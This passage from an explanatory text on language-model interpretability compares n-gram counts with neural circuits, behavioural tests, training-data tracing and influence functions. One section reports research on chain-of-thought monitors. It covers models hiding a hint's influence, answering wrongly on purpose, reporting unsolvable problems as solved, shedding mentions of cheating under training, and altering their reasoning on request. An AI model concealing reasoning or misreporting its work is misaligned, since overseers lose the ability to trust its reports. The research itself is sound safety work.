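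About 15% of the nonzero weights passed in Gao and colleagues' sparse model and 9.6% in another, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. So sparse training makes parameters much more interpretable, and parameters are where neural networks are least interpretable. But these rules only describe when a weight matters, while a reader of a bigram table knows when every count matters and exactly what it does, without any experiment.

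### Algorithms compared with table entries

The advantage of intervening on a neural network is that it can reveal a rule that covers many inputs. Gao and colleagues found such a rule in a model that predicts whether a Python list closes with one bracket or two. One part of the model detects opening brackets, an attention head averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list.

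In a simplified version, the detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the model predicts two closing brackets if the detector's average is above 0.15. After ten tokens, the average is 1/10 = 0.1 for a flat list and 2/10 = 0.2 for a nested list, so the model closes both correctly. But after 20 tokens, the nested list's average is also 0.1, and the model will close it with a single bracket. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list should cause the opposite mistake, making the model close the list with two brackets.

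Gao and colleagues made both predictions from the circuit and confirmed them on the model. The problem with long lists also occurred in ordinary models of similar ability. A table of counts contains no comparable rule. Each entry covers one short sequence, and a 5-gram model can't use an opening bracket more than four tokens back, so reading the entries could only confirm that the model has no general method for nested lists.

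A table of sums for all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, and each is clear. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one set of features to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out that it ends in 5. When they suppressed the features for the final digit of 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. But when they suppressed the features for the final digit of 59, it answered 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92. This two-part algorithm applies to all 10,000 sums, but it predicts the effect of an edit less reliably than a table would.

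### Several circuits for one behaviour

An algorithm found this way may not be the only one that fits. The tiny network that detected complaints responds to "not" or "bad" but not to both, a function called exclusive or. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on this function and tested every possible circuit in it. They found 85 that computed the function perfectly without the rest of the network.

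They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logical operation. A network could compute the function in more than one way. It could check that at least one of the words is present and then rule out cases where both are, or it could check separately for "not" without "bad" and "bad" without "not". The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. Larger networks had many more, while networks that learned several functions at once had fewer.

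In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar outside toy networks, in GPT-2, using the sentences about Mary and John. They searched for one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each chose the right name every time. After 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Even a circuit with three connections was right 86.7% of the time, and removing any one of those three from the full model made almost no difference.

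Stricter tests reduce this disagreement. Chen and colleagues scored these circuits on whether they ranked the right name above the wrong one. With another search method, they compared this kind of narrow goal with a broader one, reproducing the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their connections under the narrow goal and 34% under the broad one. The circuits were still far from identical, but some of the disagreement comes from using a narrow goal.

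Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Another is to require more of an explanation, such as that it account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out, or that it pass several kinds of test. Preferring the simplest circuit doesn't identify a single explanation, because many circuits are about equally simple. Chen and colleagues also defend the search for circuits, but think researchers should describe each circuit as one possible mechanism for the task.

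The reply about prediction works well for the bracket circuit, since any rival account would also have to predict the mistakes on long lists. It works less well for someone who wants to remove an ability or prove that a model lacks it, because disabling one circuit may leave another that does the same job, as the backup name movers did.

Linear models have a related problem during training. If "San" and "Francisco" always occur together, the training texts don't determine how the model divides the weight between them. Once the weights are set, however, there is only one account of how the model computes its score. In a neural network, researchers can know every parameter and still have several accounts of the algorithm that pass the same tests.

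## Tests of behaviour and reasoning written out by the model

Researchers can also study a language model without looking inside it, by choosing inputs carefully and comparing the outputs. This method works the same way for a table of counts and a transformer, so researchers can compare the two directly. It is also older than neural language models. Belinkov and Glass cite test suites for machine translation systems from as early as 1990. A sample of ordinary text shows how a system does on average but may leave out many constructions that a test suite can include on purpose.

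### Grammatical and ungrammatical pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each sentence and counts the pair as correct if the grammatical one is more probable. The test needs only these probabilities, not answers to questions, so it can be used even on an n-gram model.

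Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, compared only the probabilities of the two verb forms, such as "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". They call "cabinet" an attractor, a noun between the subject and the verb that differs from the subject in number. They trained small LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on sentences from Wikipedia. One network learned from labels to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and was wrong in 0.83% of cases. Another learned only to predict the next word, as a language model does, and preferred the wrong verb form in 6.78% of cases.

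Both error rates are low mainly because most sentences are easy. A network that received only the common nouns of each sentence, in order, was wrong in just 4.2% of cases. Sentences with attractors were much harder. With one attractor, the small language model was wrong in 32.6% of a sample, and a Google language model with over a billion parameters was wrong in 28.5%. With four attractors, Google's model did worse than a program that always answers "singular". Linzen and colleagues concluded that a network doesn't learn this kind of agreement well enough by predicting the next word.

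About two years later, new results overturned that conclusion. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, a 2020 review, describes how Gulordava and colleagues trained LSTMs only to predict the next word and found high accuracy on agreement in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. The review takes this as evidence that word prediction alone can teach a network a good deal about grammatical subjects.

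*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to 12 areas of English grammar, with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A program generated the pairs from templates written by linguists. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) notes that BLiMP has become a standard benchmark, and that such pairs need careful control of sentence length and word frequency, because a longer sentence or a rarer word lowers a sentence's probability whether or not it is grammatical.

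BLiMP compares the probabilities of whole sentences, which can hide a mistake. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 0.03 after "The cats" and "are" only 0.02, but gives "numerous" a probability of 0.0001 after "is" and 0.001 after "are". After "The cats", "are numerous" then has a probability of 0.00002 and "is numerous" 0.000003, so the model passes even though it gave the wrong verb a higher probability. Warstadt and colleagues tried two other scoring methods and found broadly similar results overall, with differences on some sets.

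The table gives the share of correct pairs, where guessing would score 50%. Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word can't be moved out of. For example, "Who will Elizabeth and Gregory cure?" is grammatical and "Who will Elizabeth cure and Gregory?" isn't.

| Model | Training text | All pairs | Subject-verb agreement | Islands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram | 3.1 billion tokens | 61.2% | 60.3% | 57.2% |
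| LSTM | 83 million | 69.8% | 80.1% | 46.6% |
| Transformer-XL | 103 million | 69.6% | 76.0% | 48.4% |
| GPT-2 | about 8 billion | 81.5% | 89.0% | 70.6% |
| Individual people | | 88.6% | 90.9% | 84.9% |

These models are now very old, but the comparison with the 5-gram model is still useful. The LSTM did better overall though it was trained on about a thirty-seventh as much text, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the 5-gram model's lower score. The human figure is for individuals; the majority of 20 people agreed with the linguists' labels on 96.4% of the pairs they judged.

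### Predictable failures and unexplained successes

Nobody has to run a 5-gram model to know that it will fail on some sentences. Consider two openings:

- "The keys to the old wooden cabinet"
- "The key to the old wooden cabinet"

A 5-gram model predicts the verb from the last four words, which are "the old wooden cabinet" whether the subject is "key" or "keys". The subject therefore doesn't affect the probability it gives to "is" or to "are". Whichever verb it gives the higher probability will be right for one subject and wrong for the other. On a test made up of such pairs of openings, the model will score exactly 50%, however much text its builders used and however they smoothed the counts. Scoring the whole sentence wouldn't help, because no sequence of five words contains both the subject and the verb.

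We can also predict that the model will fail on the half with the keys, where "cabinet" is an attractor, because "cabinet is" must be more common than "cabinet are". Warstadt and colleagues found that attractors did consistently mislead their 5-gram model.

Smoothing also explains a failure within the four-word limit. When an adjective came between a word like "that" and its noun, as in "that nice man", the 5-gram model's accuracy fell by 35 points on average, while the neural models lost only three to five points. On one set of pairs, such as "Tracy praises those lucky guys" and "Tracy praises those lucky guy", the 5-gram model scored 50%. If neither "those lucky guys" nor "those lucky guy" occurred in the training text, the smoothed model falls back on what usually follows "lucky", so "those" has no influence on the choice.

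A neural model's success doesn't follow from its design in this way. An LSTM can keep track of whether the subject is singular or plural across any number of words, but its definition doesn't guarantee that it will learn to. Even if a probe finds information in a network's vectors, the output may not reflect it. Belinkov and Glass describe a study of machine translation in which a classifier predicted the tense from a network's vectors about 90% of the time, while the translations had the right tense only 79% of the time.

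When a network does choose the right verb, several rules could explain it. Linzen and colleagues tested some of them with openings that differ in a single word:

| Rule for the next verb | "The toys of the boy…" (plural verb) | "The toys that the boy…" (singular verb) |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the first noun | right | wrong |
| Agree with the nearest noun | wrong | right |
| Agree with the verb's own subject | right | right |

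They wrote 40 openings of each kind, with every combination of singular and plural nouns. The network trained on number labels was right on all 40 openings with "of" and on 37 of the 40 with "that". Either of the first two rules would have failed on 20 openings of one kind, so neither describes the network. The rule that a verb agrees with its own subject fits the results much better.

But that description failed on a longer opening. After "The houses that the man from the office across the street", the next verb should be singular to agree with "man", but the network predicted a plural. It also predicted a plural verb in "The ship that the player drives has a very high speed", which contains no plural noun. Linzen and colleagues suggest that the network treated "drives" as a plural noun. Someone who knew only the rule about subjects wouldn't have expected either mistake, whereas the 5-gram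 model's failures follow from its definition.

### How far a description of behaviour extends

A model that scores well on one kind of pair may still fail on a closely related kind. Two of BLiMP's sets test when English requires "that" and when it requires a word like "who" or "what". The correct sentences in the first set use "that", as in "Christina forgot that all plays that win worry Dana". Those in the second use a question word, as in "Martin did find out what every cashier that shouldn't drink wore". The LSTM scored 97% on the first set and 14% on the second. A program that always preferred "that" would score 100% and 0%, so the LSTM probably strongly favoured "that" and had learned little of the rule. GPT-2 scored 94% and 56%, and people scored 92% and 75%.

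Trends in behaviour can also be poor guides to later models. Warstadt and colleagues retrained the smaller networks on different amounts of text and found that Transformer-XL's accuracy on islands rose by about 0.4 points with each doubling. They estimated that the two smaller networks would need well over 10²⁰ tokens to match people on the hardest phenomena. GPT-2's training text was a little over six doublings larger than Transformer-XL's, so the trend would predict a gain of about 2.5 points on islands. The actual gain was 22 points. This isn't a strict test of the trend, because GPT-2 was a different model trained on different text, but nobody could have predicted its result from the earlier scores.

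Another problem is that current models can answer the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and each could solve every group at least some of the time. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants, they averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Questions about what is visible in a picture accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

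How well a high average predicts the next case depends on how the mistakes are distributed. Suppose a model answers 400 questions, in 100 groups of four variants, and gets 12 wrong. Its accuracy is 97%. If the mistakes fill three whole groups, the other 97 groups are perfect, and a short description such as "can't read neon signs" might cover every failure. If each mistake is in a different group, only 88 groups are perfect. In each of the other 12, the model gets three variants right and one wrong, so no description of the topic would identify the failures in advance.

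Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, so their figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. The models are also improving. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the benchmark in the preceding six months.

A model that makes mistakes can still be predictable if it makes them consistently. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images, includes 226 questions that each model answered three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right every time on 193 of them, wrong every time on 20, and inconsistent on 13. Most of its failures were repeatable, and its answers on one run were a good predictor of its answers on the next. The smaller GPT-6 Luna was inconsistent on 100 questions, or 44%.

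A single score can hide differences in how consistently models solve problems. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol on 25 problems, and their first-run scores were too close to separate the models statistically. Astra solved all 25 problems in all three runs, while Sol solved only 16 of them in all three.

Made-up words can also test whether a model's behaviour extends beyond familiar examples. Warstadt and colleagues recommended them for checking whether GPT-2 had a general concept of singular and plural or had only learned about particular nouns. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared several models with people on made-up words, though not on grammar. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave the same answer in all three repeats for only 32% of the two-choice items in one experiment and 36% in another. Random choices would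 agree 25% of the time, so GPT-4o showed hardly any stable behaviour to describe. The study also found that models accessed over the internet varied somewhat between runs, even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

These checks are unnecessary for an n-gram model, because it gives the same next-word probabilities whenever the last n − 1 words are the same. With a neural model, testers have to try changes to the text to find out which ones affect its predictions.

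### Asking a model for its reasons

Neural language models can at least produce a further kind of evidence, because people can ask them for reasons. A linear classifier outputs only a score. The restaurant bigram model can produce text, but if someone asked it why it produced "food", its reply would depend only on the last word of the question, so it couldn't describe the calculation behind "food".

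Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike an explanation written after the answer, this reasoning can be part of the computation that produces the answer, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next prediction. If the model writes that 6 times 7 is 42, attention heads can later copy the 42, so the model doesn't have to work it out again.

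The reasoning a model writes out need not be its whole computation, or an accurate account of it. The text shows none of the work that the layers do for each token. For example, a model that adds in two parallel parts, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, could still write that it carried the one, since people usually explain addition that way.

Researchers test whether written reasoning is faithful by introducing a known influence. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) proposed a set of such tests. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) ran six of them on 12 models and describes their design. A second model, the monitor, reads the written reasoning and some information about the task, but not the final answer. One test adds hints about the answers to questions from GPQA, a collection of difficult science questions, and the monitor has to detect the hints' influence.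 Other tests give the tested model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose, or stored information about the user that could affect its advice.

The tests also cover reasoning without a planted influence. In one, the monitor has to name the theorems that the model applies to a problem. In another, the monitor has to predict whether the model will claim to have completed a task when it should have said that information was missing. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* found that models can notice that a problem has no solution and still report it as solved, so this failure is hard to catch from the answer alone.

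The results are harder to interpret because a hint can be present without affecting the answer. Suppose a model chooses answer B in 20 runs out of 100 without a hint, and in 70 out of 100 with a hint that points to B. The hint accounts for about 50 of those 70 answers, and the other 20 would probably have been B anyway. If the reasoning cites the hint in only 50 of the 70 runs, it may still be completely faithful. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the test data and a method that makes the estimates less sensitive to questions where random variation dominates.

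The tests also have to penalise a monitor that flags every answer as influenced. They use a score called g-mean², which multiplies the share of influenced answers that the monitor detects by the share of other answers that it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 80% of the influenced answers and clears 90% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags every answer scores 1 × 0 = 0.

According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading a model's written reasoning can be far more effective for detecting misbehaviour than watching only its actions and outputs. However, this doesn't show that the reasoning is a complete account of the model's computation, because a monitor can recognise a bad intention from reasoning that leaves out most of what the model computed.

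### When reasoning has to appear in the text

A model seems more likely to write down how it used a hint when the hint requires more work. *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that eleven models readily followed simple hints, including wrong ones. When a hint required real calculation, the models wrote out the calculation in their reasoning. Emmons and colleagues had found the same pattern earlier and called it the necessity effect.

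The structure of a transformer suggests why, since the model has a limited number of layers in which to compute each token. Copying a suggested answer takes little computation and can happen entirely in the activations. A long calculation may not fit in those layers, in which case the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of how the model reached its answer on hard problems than on easy ones. If the text doesn't mention a simple hint, that is very weak evidence that the hint didn't affect the answer.

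The same post also finds that later stages of training change how faithful the reasoning is, and in some cases make it less faithful. It compares four versions of the open model OLMo-3: one trained only to predict text, and one from each of the three later stages. This is only one model, and other training recipes may have different effects.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies one way training can make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor, which is to reward something other than what the developers want. It also lists causes proposed by other researchers. Developers may train the model against a monitor that reads its reasoning, or accidentally let a grader see the reasoning. If a grader penalises reasoning that mentions cheating, training could remove the mention but leave the cheating. The reasoning may change even if graders see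 only the answer, because the same network produces both, and rewarding the answer adjusts parameters that also affect the reasoning.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, warned that a model's written reasoning might be a fragile source of evidence. It recommended using this reasoning alongside other safety methods and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

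### Less reasoning on the page

By late 2026, the warning looked justified. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and other OpenAI researchers found that a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. If a more capable model can do more in its activations, fewer problems require it to write out its steps, and the necessity effect keeps less of its reasoning visible.

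Developers' decisions also affect transparency. The business publication Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI researchers who compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra linked the decline in transparency to greater ability, architecture, training methods and the wish to save computation. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes one such decision, an architectural change that lets OpenAI's models compute for longer before producing each token of reasoning. The change seems to make the models more capable, but it may leave less reasoning for people to read.

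Written reasoning may also be easier for a model to adjust. In one OpenAI test, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to modify its written reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

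Innocent-looking written reasoning is weaker evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model can more easily change that reasoning on request. Greater control over the text isn't proof of deception, though, and it may not make monitoring fail. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared how well 12 models could control their reasoning with how well a monitor could read it, and found that the relationship varied with the type of control and the test. In some of OpenAI's tests, according to Inc. Russia, models with more control were no better at evading monitoring.

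Developers can recover some of the lost visibility by using a smaller model that writes out more of its reasoning. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a relatively small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a stronger model that wrote less. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computation, which is expensive for a company that answers millions of requests.

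## Experiments that compare or combine word counts with neural networks

Anyone with a 5-gram model's table can predict some of the model's mistakes without running it. If counts from a transformer's training text also predicted its behavior, people could describe the transformer in terms of phrases they can look up. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) measured how often such counts predict a transformer's behavior.

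### Describing a transformer with n-gram rules

Nguyen's main model was a transformer with 160 million parameters that had learned from TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. An n-gram rule takes up to seven of the most recent tokens and does one of three things with each: keep it, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token. The rule then looks up the resulting pattern in the training text and gives each token t the probability

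P(t) = (times t follows the pattern) / (times any token follows the pattern).

One rule for predicting the word after "the tired dog" uses whatever followed that phrase in the stories. Another drops "tired" and uses whatever followed "the dog". A third replaces "tired" with a wildcard, which pools whatever followed "the brown dog", "the furry dog" and every other phrase of that form. Nguyen included wildcards because the next word often doesn't depend on which adjective came before the noun. There are two different rules with one token of context, 13 with three, and several hundred with seven.

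For each position in a story, Nguyen calculated the probabilities from every rule and selected the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. In the main results, distance is the largest difference between the two probabilities for any one token. On 100 new stories, the selected rule and the transformer had the same top token 78.9% of the time, while the transformer's top token was the actual next token only 69.6% of the time. For a transformer with 1.4 billion parameters trained on Wikipedia, the rule's and transformer's top tokens matched 67.7% of the time.

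### Selecting the rule afterwards

The method selects a rule by using the transformer's output, so these percentages don't mean that someone with only the training text could predict 79% of the transformer's choices. Suppose that after "the tired dog", one rule gives "slept" 0.8 and "barked" 0.2, and another gives "slept" 0.4 and "barked" 0.6. If the transformer gives "slept" 0.75, the first rule is closer. If it gives "slept" 0.45 and "barked" 0.55, the second is closer. The closer rule has the same top word as the transformer in both cases, so both count as matches, but someone who had only the two rules couldn't tell which word the transformer would prefer.

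Nguyen's results let us estimate how much this matters. The first row below uses a single rule, fixed in advance, which takes the longest ending of the context, up to seven tokens, that occurs in the training text. The other rows use the best rule at each position.

| Rules | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Longest matching ending, fixed in advance | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Any ending, selected afterwards | 65.2% | 52.7% |
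| Tokens can also be dropped | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| Tokens can also be dropped or replaced with wildcards | 78.9% | 67.7% |

The first two rows use the same counts, so the difference of almost nine points comes entirely from choosing the length after seeing the answer. The later rows add new kinds of rule, but this also gives more rules to choose from. The relevant figures for someone who wants to know in advance what a transformer will do are 57% and 44%.

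A large enough set of rules would match any model. For example, if every word in the vocabulary had a rule that always predicted it, the agreement would be 100% but meaningless. Nguyen therefore also measured how much probability would have to move between tokens to turn the rule's prediction into the transformer's. This fell from 74% to 27% as the context grew from one token to seven. The rules therefore capture something real about the transformer, but with a 27% difference they are far from an exact description of it.

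Nguyen says the rules are descriptions and that an explanation would have to predict when and why each one applies. The rules are post-hoc explanations in Lipton's sense, and there is no evidence that the transformer follows the selected rule.

### What the rules leave out

Some of the remaining fifth or third of predictions may be noise. Nguyen trained the stories model five times on the same text in different orders. When the five models made similar predictions, some rule usually came close to them, even if the context was rare in the training text. When the models disagreed, no single rule could fit them all. A prediction that depends on the order of the training data probably can't be explained in terms of phrases.

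Other mismatches are harder to classify, because the rule can be right where the transformer is wrong. One story continues "loved to climb. She climbed". After "She", the transformer's top prediction was "would". The closest rule matched "loved to climb", any token, then "She", and predicted "climb", which agrees with the story.

The rules also can't use anything more than seven tokens back, and unlike an induction head, they can't copy a new name from earlier in the story. Nguyen deliberately excluded this kind of learning from the context, and notes that answering a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics clearly takes more than matching tokens. Similar rules about categories of words might work better, but nobody has a list of the right categories.

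Among the models Nguyen tested, the larger ones were about as easy to describe as the smaller ones. Agreement on TinyStories stayed at 78% to 80% for models with 160 million, 420 million and 1.4 billion parameters. These models are all tiny by current standards, so we can infer little about a chatbot from them.

Some evidence suggests that neural models calculate something like n-gram probabilities. Early in training, the predictions of Nguyen's transformer were close to those of rules with short contexts, and they later moved towards those of rules with longer contexts. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes the same progression in GPT-2, where predictions first came to resemble single-word frequencies. It also reports that some neurons in another family of models respond to only a few specific n-grams. *Induction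 Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can implement versions of classical smoothing if it spreads its attention over several partial matches instead of a single exact one. Experiments would have to show whether trained models do this.

### Finding the source of a count

The restaurant bigram model gives "want" a probability of 0.33 after "i". To explain why, a program can print all 827 places where the diners said "I want" and the 1,706 where they said "I" followed by something else. These passages alone determine the probability. Deleting one "I want" changes it from 827 / 2,533 to 826 / 2,532.

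To do this for trillions of words, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, replaced the table of counts with a suffix array. This is a list of every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow. For the text "to be or not to be", the sorted list is:

- "be" (starts at word 6)
- "be or not to be" (2)
- "not to be" (4)
- "or not to be" (3)
- "to be" (5)
- "to be or not to be" (1)

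The array stores only the numbers 6, 2, 4, 3, 5, 1. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the array, so a program only has to find the first and the last. "To be" occurs twice, at words 5 and 1, which are the last two entries. Because the array is sorted, the program can search it by repeatedly halving the range, as a person does with a dictionary, and about 40 halvings are enough for a trillion tokens.

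The array can count phrases of any length. For 1.4 trillion tokens, a table of 5-grams would need 28 terabytes, while the array and the text together need about 10. Counting a phrase takes under 20 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues used the array to build an ∞-gram model, which finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the training text and counts what followed it. For the prompt "whether to be or not to", the longest ending in the toy text is "to be or not to". It occurs once, followed by "be", so the model gives "be" a probability of 1.

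### Matching a neural model's output to its training text

The same index can search for a neural model's output. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, applied it to the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes all their training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace has five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match.
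2. Multiply together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, and keep the stretches with the lowest products. This favours long stretches with rare words. An answer of 458 tokens keeps 23.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the whole conversation.

OLMoTrace takes about 4.5 seconds to find word-for-word matches between an average answer from OLMo and the model's training data. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found web pages containing the same words, which a reader could open to judge their reliability. In another case, OLMo solved a combinatorics competition problem, and one line of its calculation was in the training data verbatim.

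A match can easily mislead, as the second example shows. The model may have memorised the line, or it may have done the calculation and written it the same way many textbooks would. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the output, or even as supporting evidence for it. If a sentence occurs a thousand times in the training data, deleting the one copy shown to the user would probably not change the output.

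Exact matching can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether pieces of code could be traced after their variables were renamed. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of seven tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. In pieces of more than 15 tokens, the new names broke the match into short fragments that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranked first.

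### Estimating the influence of a training example

Influence functions address causation more directly. They estimate how a model's output would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. Barez and colleagues derive the formula from the fact that training ideally stops where the average loss is at a minimum, so its slope is zero. Let ε be the extra weight on one example, ∇L the slope of that example's loss with respect to each parameter, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures its curvature. The extra weight tilts the loss by ε × ∇L, and the parameters move until the slope is zero again:

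H × (change in parameters) + ε × ∇L = 0.

Therefore

change in parameters = −ε × H⁻¹∇L.

If M is the output of interest and ∇M is its slope with respect to each parameter, then

change in M ≈ ε × influence, where influence = −∇M · H⁻¹∇L.

We can check this on the bigram model, where recounting gives the exact answer. Let the only parameter be p, the probability that "want" follows "i", which is 827 / 2,533. The loss for one "I want" is −ln p, and its slope is −1/p = −3.06. The curvature of the average loss is 1 / (p(1 − p)) = 4.55. If M is p, then ∇M is 1 and the influence is 3.06 / 4.55 = 0.67. Deleting the example means ε = −1 / 2,533, so p should fall by about 0.00027. Recounting without the example gives 826 / 2,532, which is also lower by about 0.00027.

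A transformer with 8 billion parameters would need a matrix H with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Barez and colleagues report that the original formula also performs poorly on neural networks, because training rarely stops exactly at a minimum and H often has no usable inverse. Newer versions therefore estimate how the parameters would respond if they also had to stay near their present values and leave the model's other predictions almost unchanged. These versions also approximate the curvature one layer at a time. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, one popular approximation stores two matrices with 34 million entries in total, instead of one with 2.8 × 10¹⁴.

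Influence functions can find training examples that share no phrases with the output. Barez and colleagues describe a model that translated an English paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. The influential training text described the career of a singer and actress in English sentences followed by Chinese translations. A search for matching phrases wouldn't have found this text, although it could plausibly have helped the model learn to translate.

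Still, a high score is only an estimate, and what it estimates differs somewhat from the effect of deleting the example and retraining. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores for large language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the examples. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that someone looking for the source of a grammatical construction may also get examples that score highly because of another feature that tends to occur with it. For instance, a search for the origin of passive sentences might turn up scientific articles because of their vocabulary.

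The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspected text. Ilyas and colleagues (2022) did this systematically with a method called datamodels, training many models on random subsets of the data. They then fitted a linear regression to predict a model's output based on which examples were in its training set. Each training example gets one weight, much as each word does in a linear text model. Training that many copies of a large language model would be far too expensive.

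### The accuracy of n-gram and neural models

N-gram models remained competitive for longer than one might expect. Shareghi, Gerz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Some Love to Your n-grams*, compared them with neural models on 50 languages. A simple extension of modified Kneser-Ney smoothing predicted text better than an LSTM on 42 of them, and n-gram models were up to 15,000 times quicker to train. The slides for their talk, *A bit of Progress and Stronger n-gram LM Baselines* (2019), give the average perplexities, where lower is better:

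| Model | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 1,460 |
| Modified Kneser-Ney | 1,077 |
| Extended Kneser-Ney | 936 |
| Neural model that reads characters | 878 |
| Bayesian n-gram model | 847 |
| Character model with added linguistic knowledge | 781 |

Perplexities this high mean that none of the models predicted well, and a few difficult languages can heavily influence such an average. The n-gram models did best where there was little training text or where many test words were new. The neural models did better on larger collections of text in three languages. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since current language models are trained on trillions of tokens.

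More text also helps n-gram models. Liu and colleagues counted phrases in 360 billion tokens, after removing training documents that overlapped too much with the test documents, and tested the counts on many kinds of documents. A 5-gram model gave the correct next token a probability above one half 29% of the time, compared with 47% for the ∞-gram model. When the matching phrase had at least 15 tokens, the ∞-gram model was right more than 75% of the time. It was good at completing long words, stock phrases and names such as "Trinity College", but poor at predicting tokens that depended on facts, such as which name should come next.

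Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, compared counts with transformers on the same text and the same amount of context. They also built tree-grams, which repeatedly merge the vectors of neighbouring tokens until one vector represents the whole context. Tree-grams predicted better than the other n-gram methods and did about as well as the best transformers for contexts of up to about eight tokens. Deep transformers were better with longer contexts. As with any n-gram model, the user knows exactly how much context a tree-gram can use. But most of its accuracy comes from replacing the readable table of counts with unlabelled vectors and matrices.

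One can also leave the counts readable and average them with a neural model's predictions:

P = λ × P(counts) + (1 − λ) × P(neural).

If λ is 0.2, a word with a probability of 1 from the counts and 0.4 from the neural model gets a combined probability of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.2 + 0.32 = 0.52. A reader can trace the 0.2 to particular documents but not the 0.32. Averaging them this way reduced perplexity by up to 73% compared with the neural model alone, and it helped even a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters. Counts and networks evidently make different mistakes, since the ∞-gram model was right more than 20% of the time on tokens to which Llama 2 gave a very low probability.

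### Exact passages with a neural measure of similarity

Gerz and colleagues suggested in 2019 that n-gram models might close some of the gap by using word vectors. *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-head Ngram Models* (Kim, Mantena and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach with Induction-Gram, which adds a hand-built induction head to an ∞-gram model so that the model can search the current text as well as the training text. *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* (2025) is a later version under a new name.

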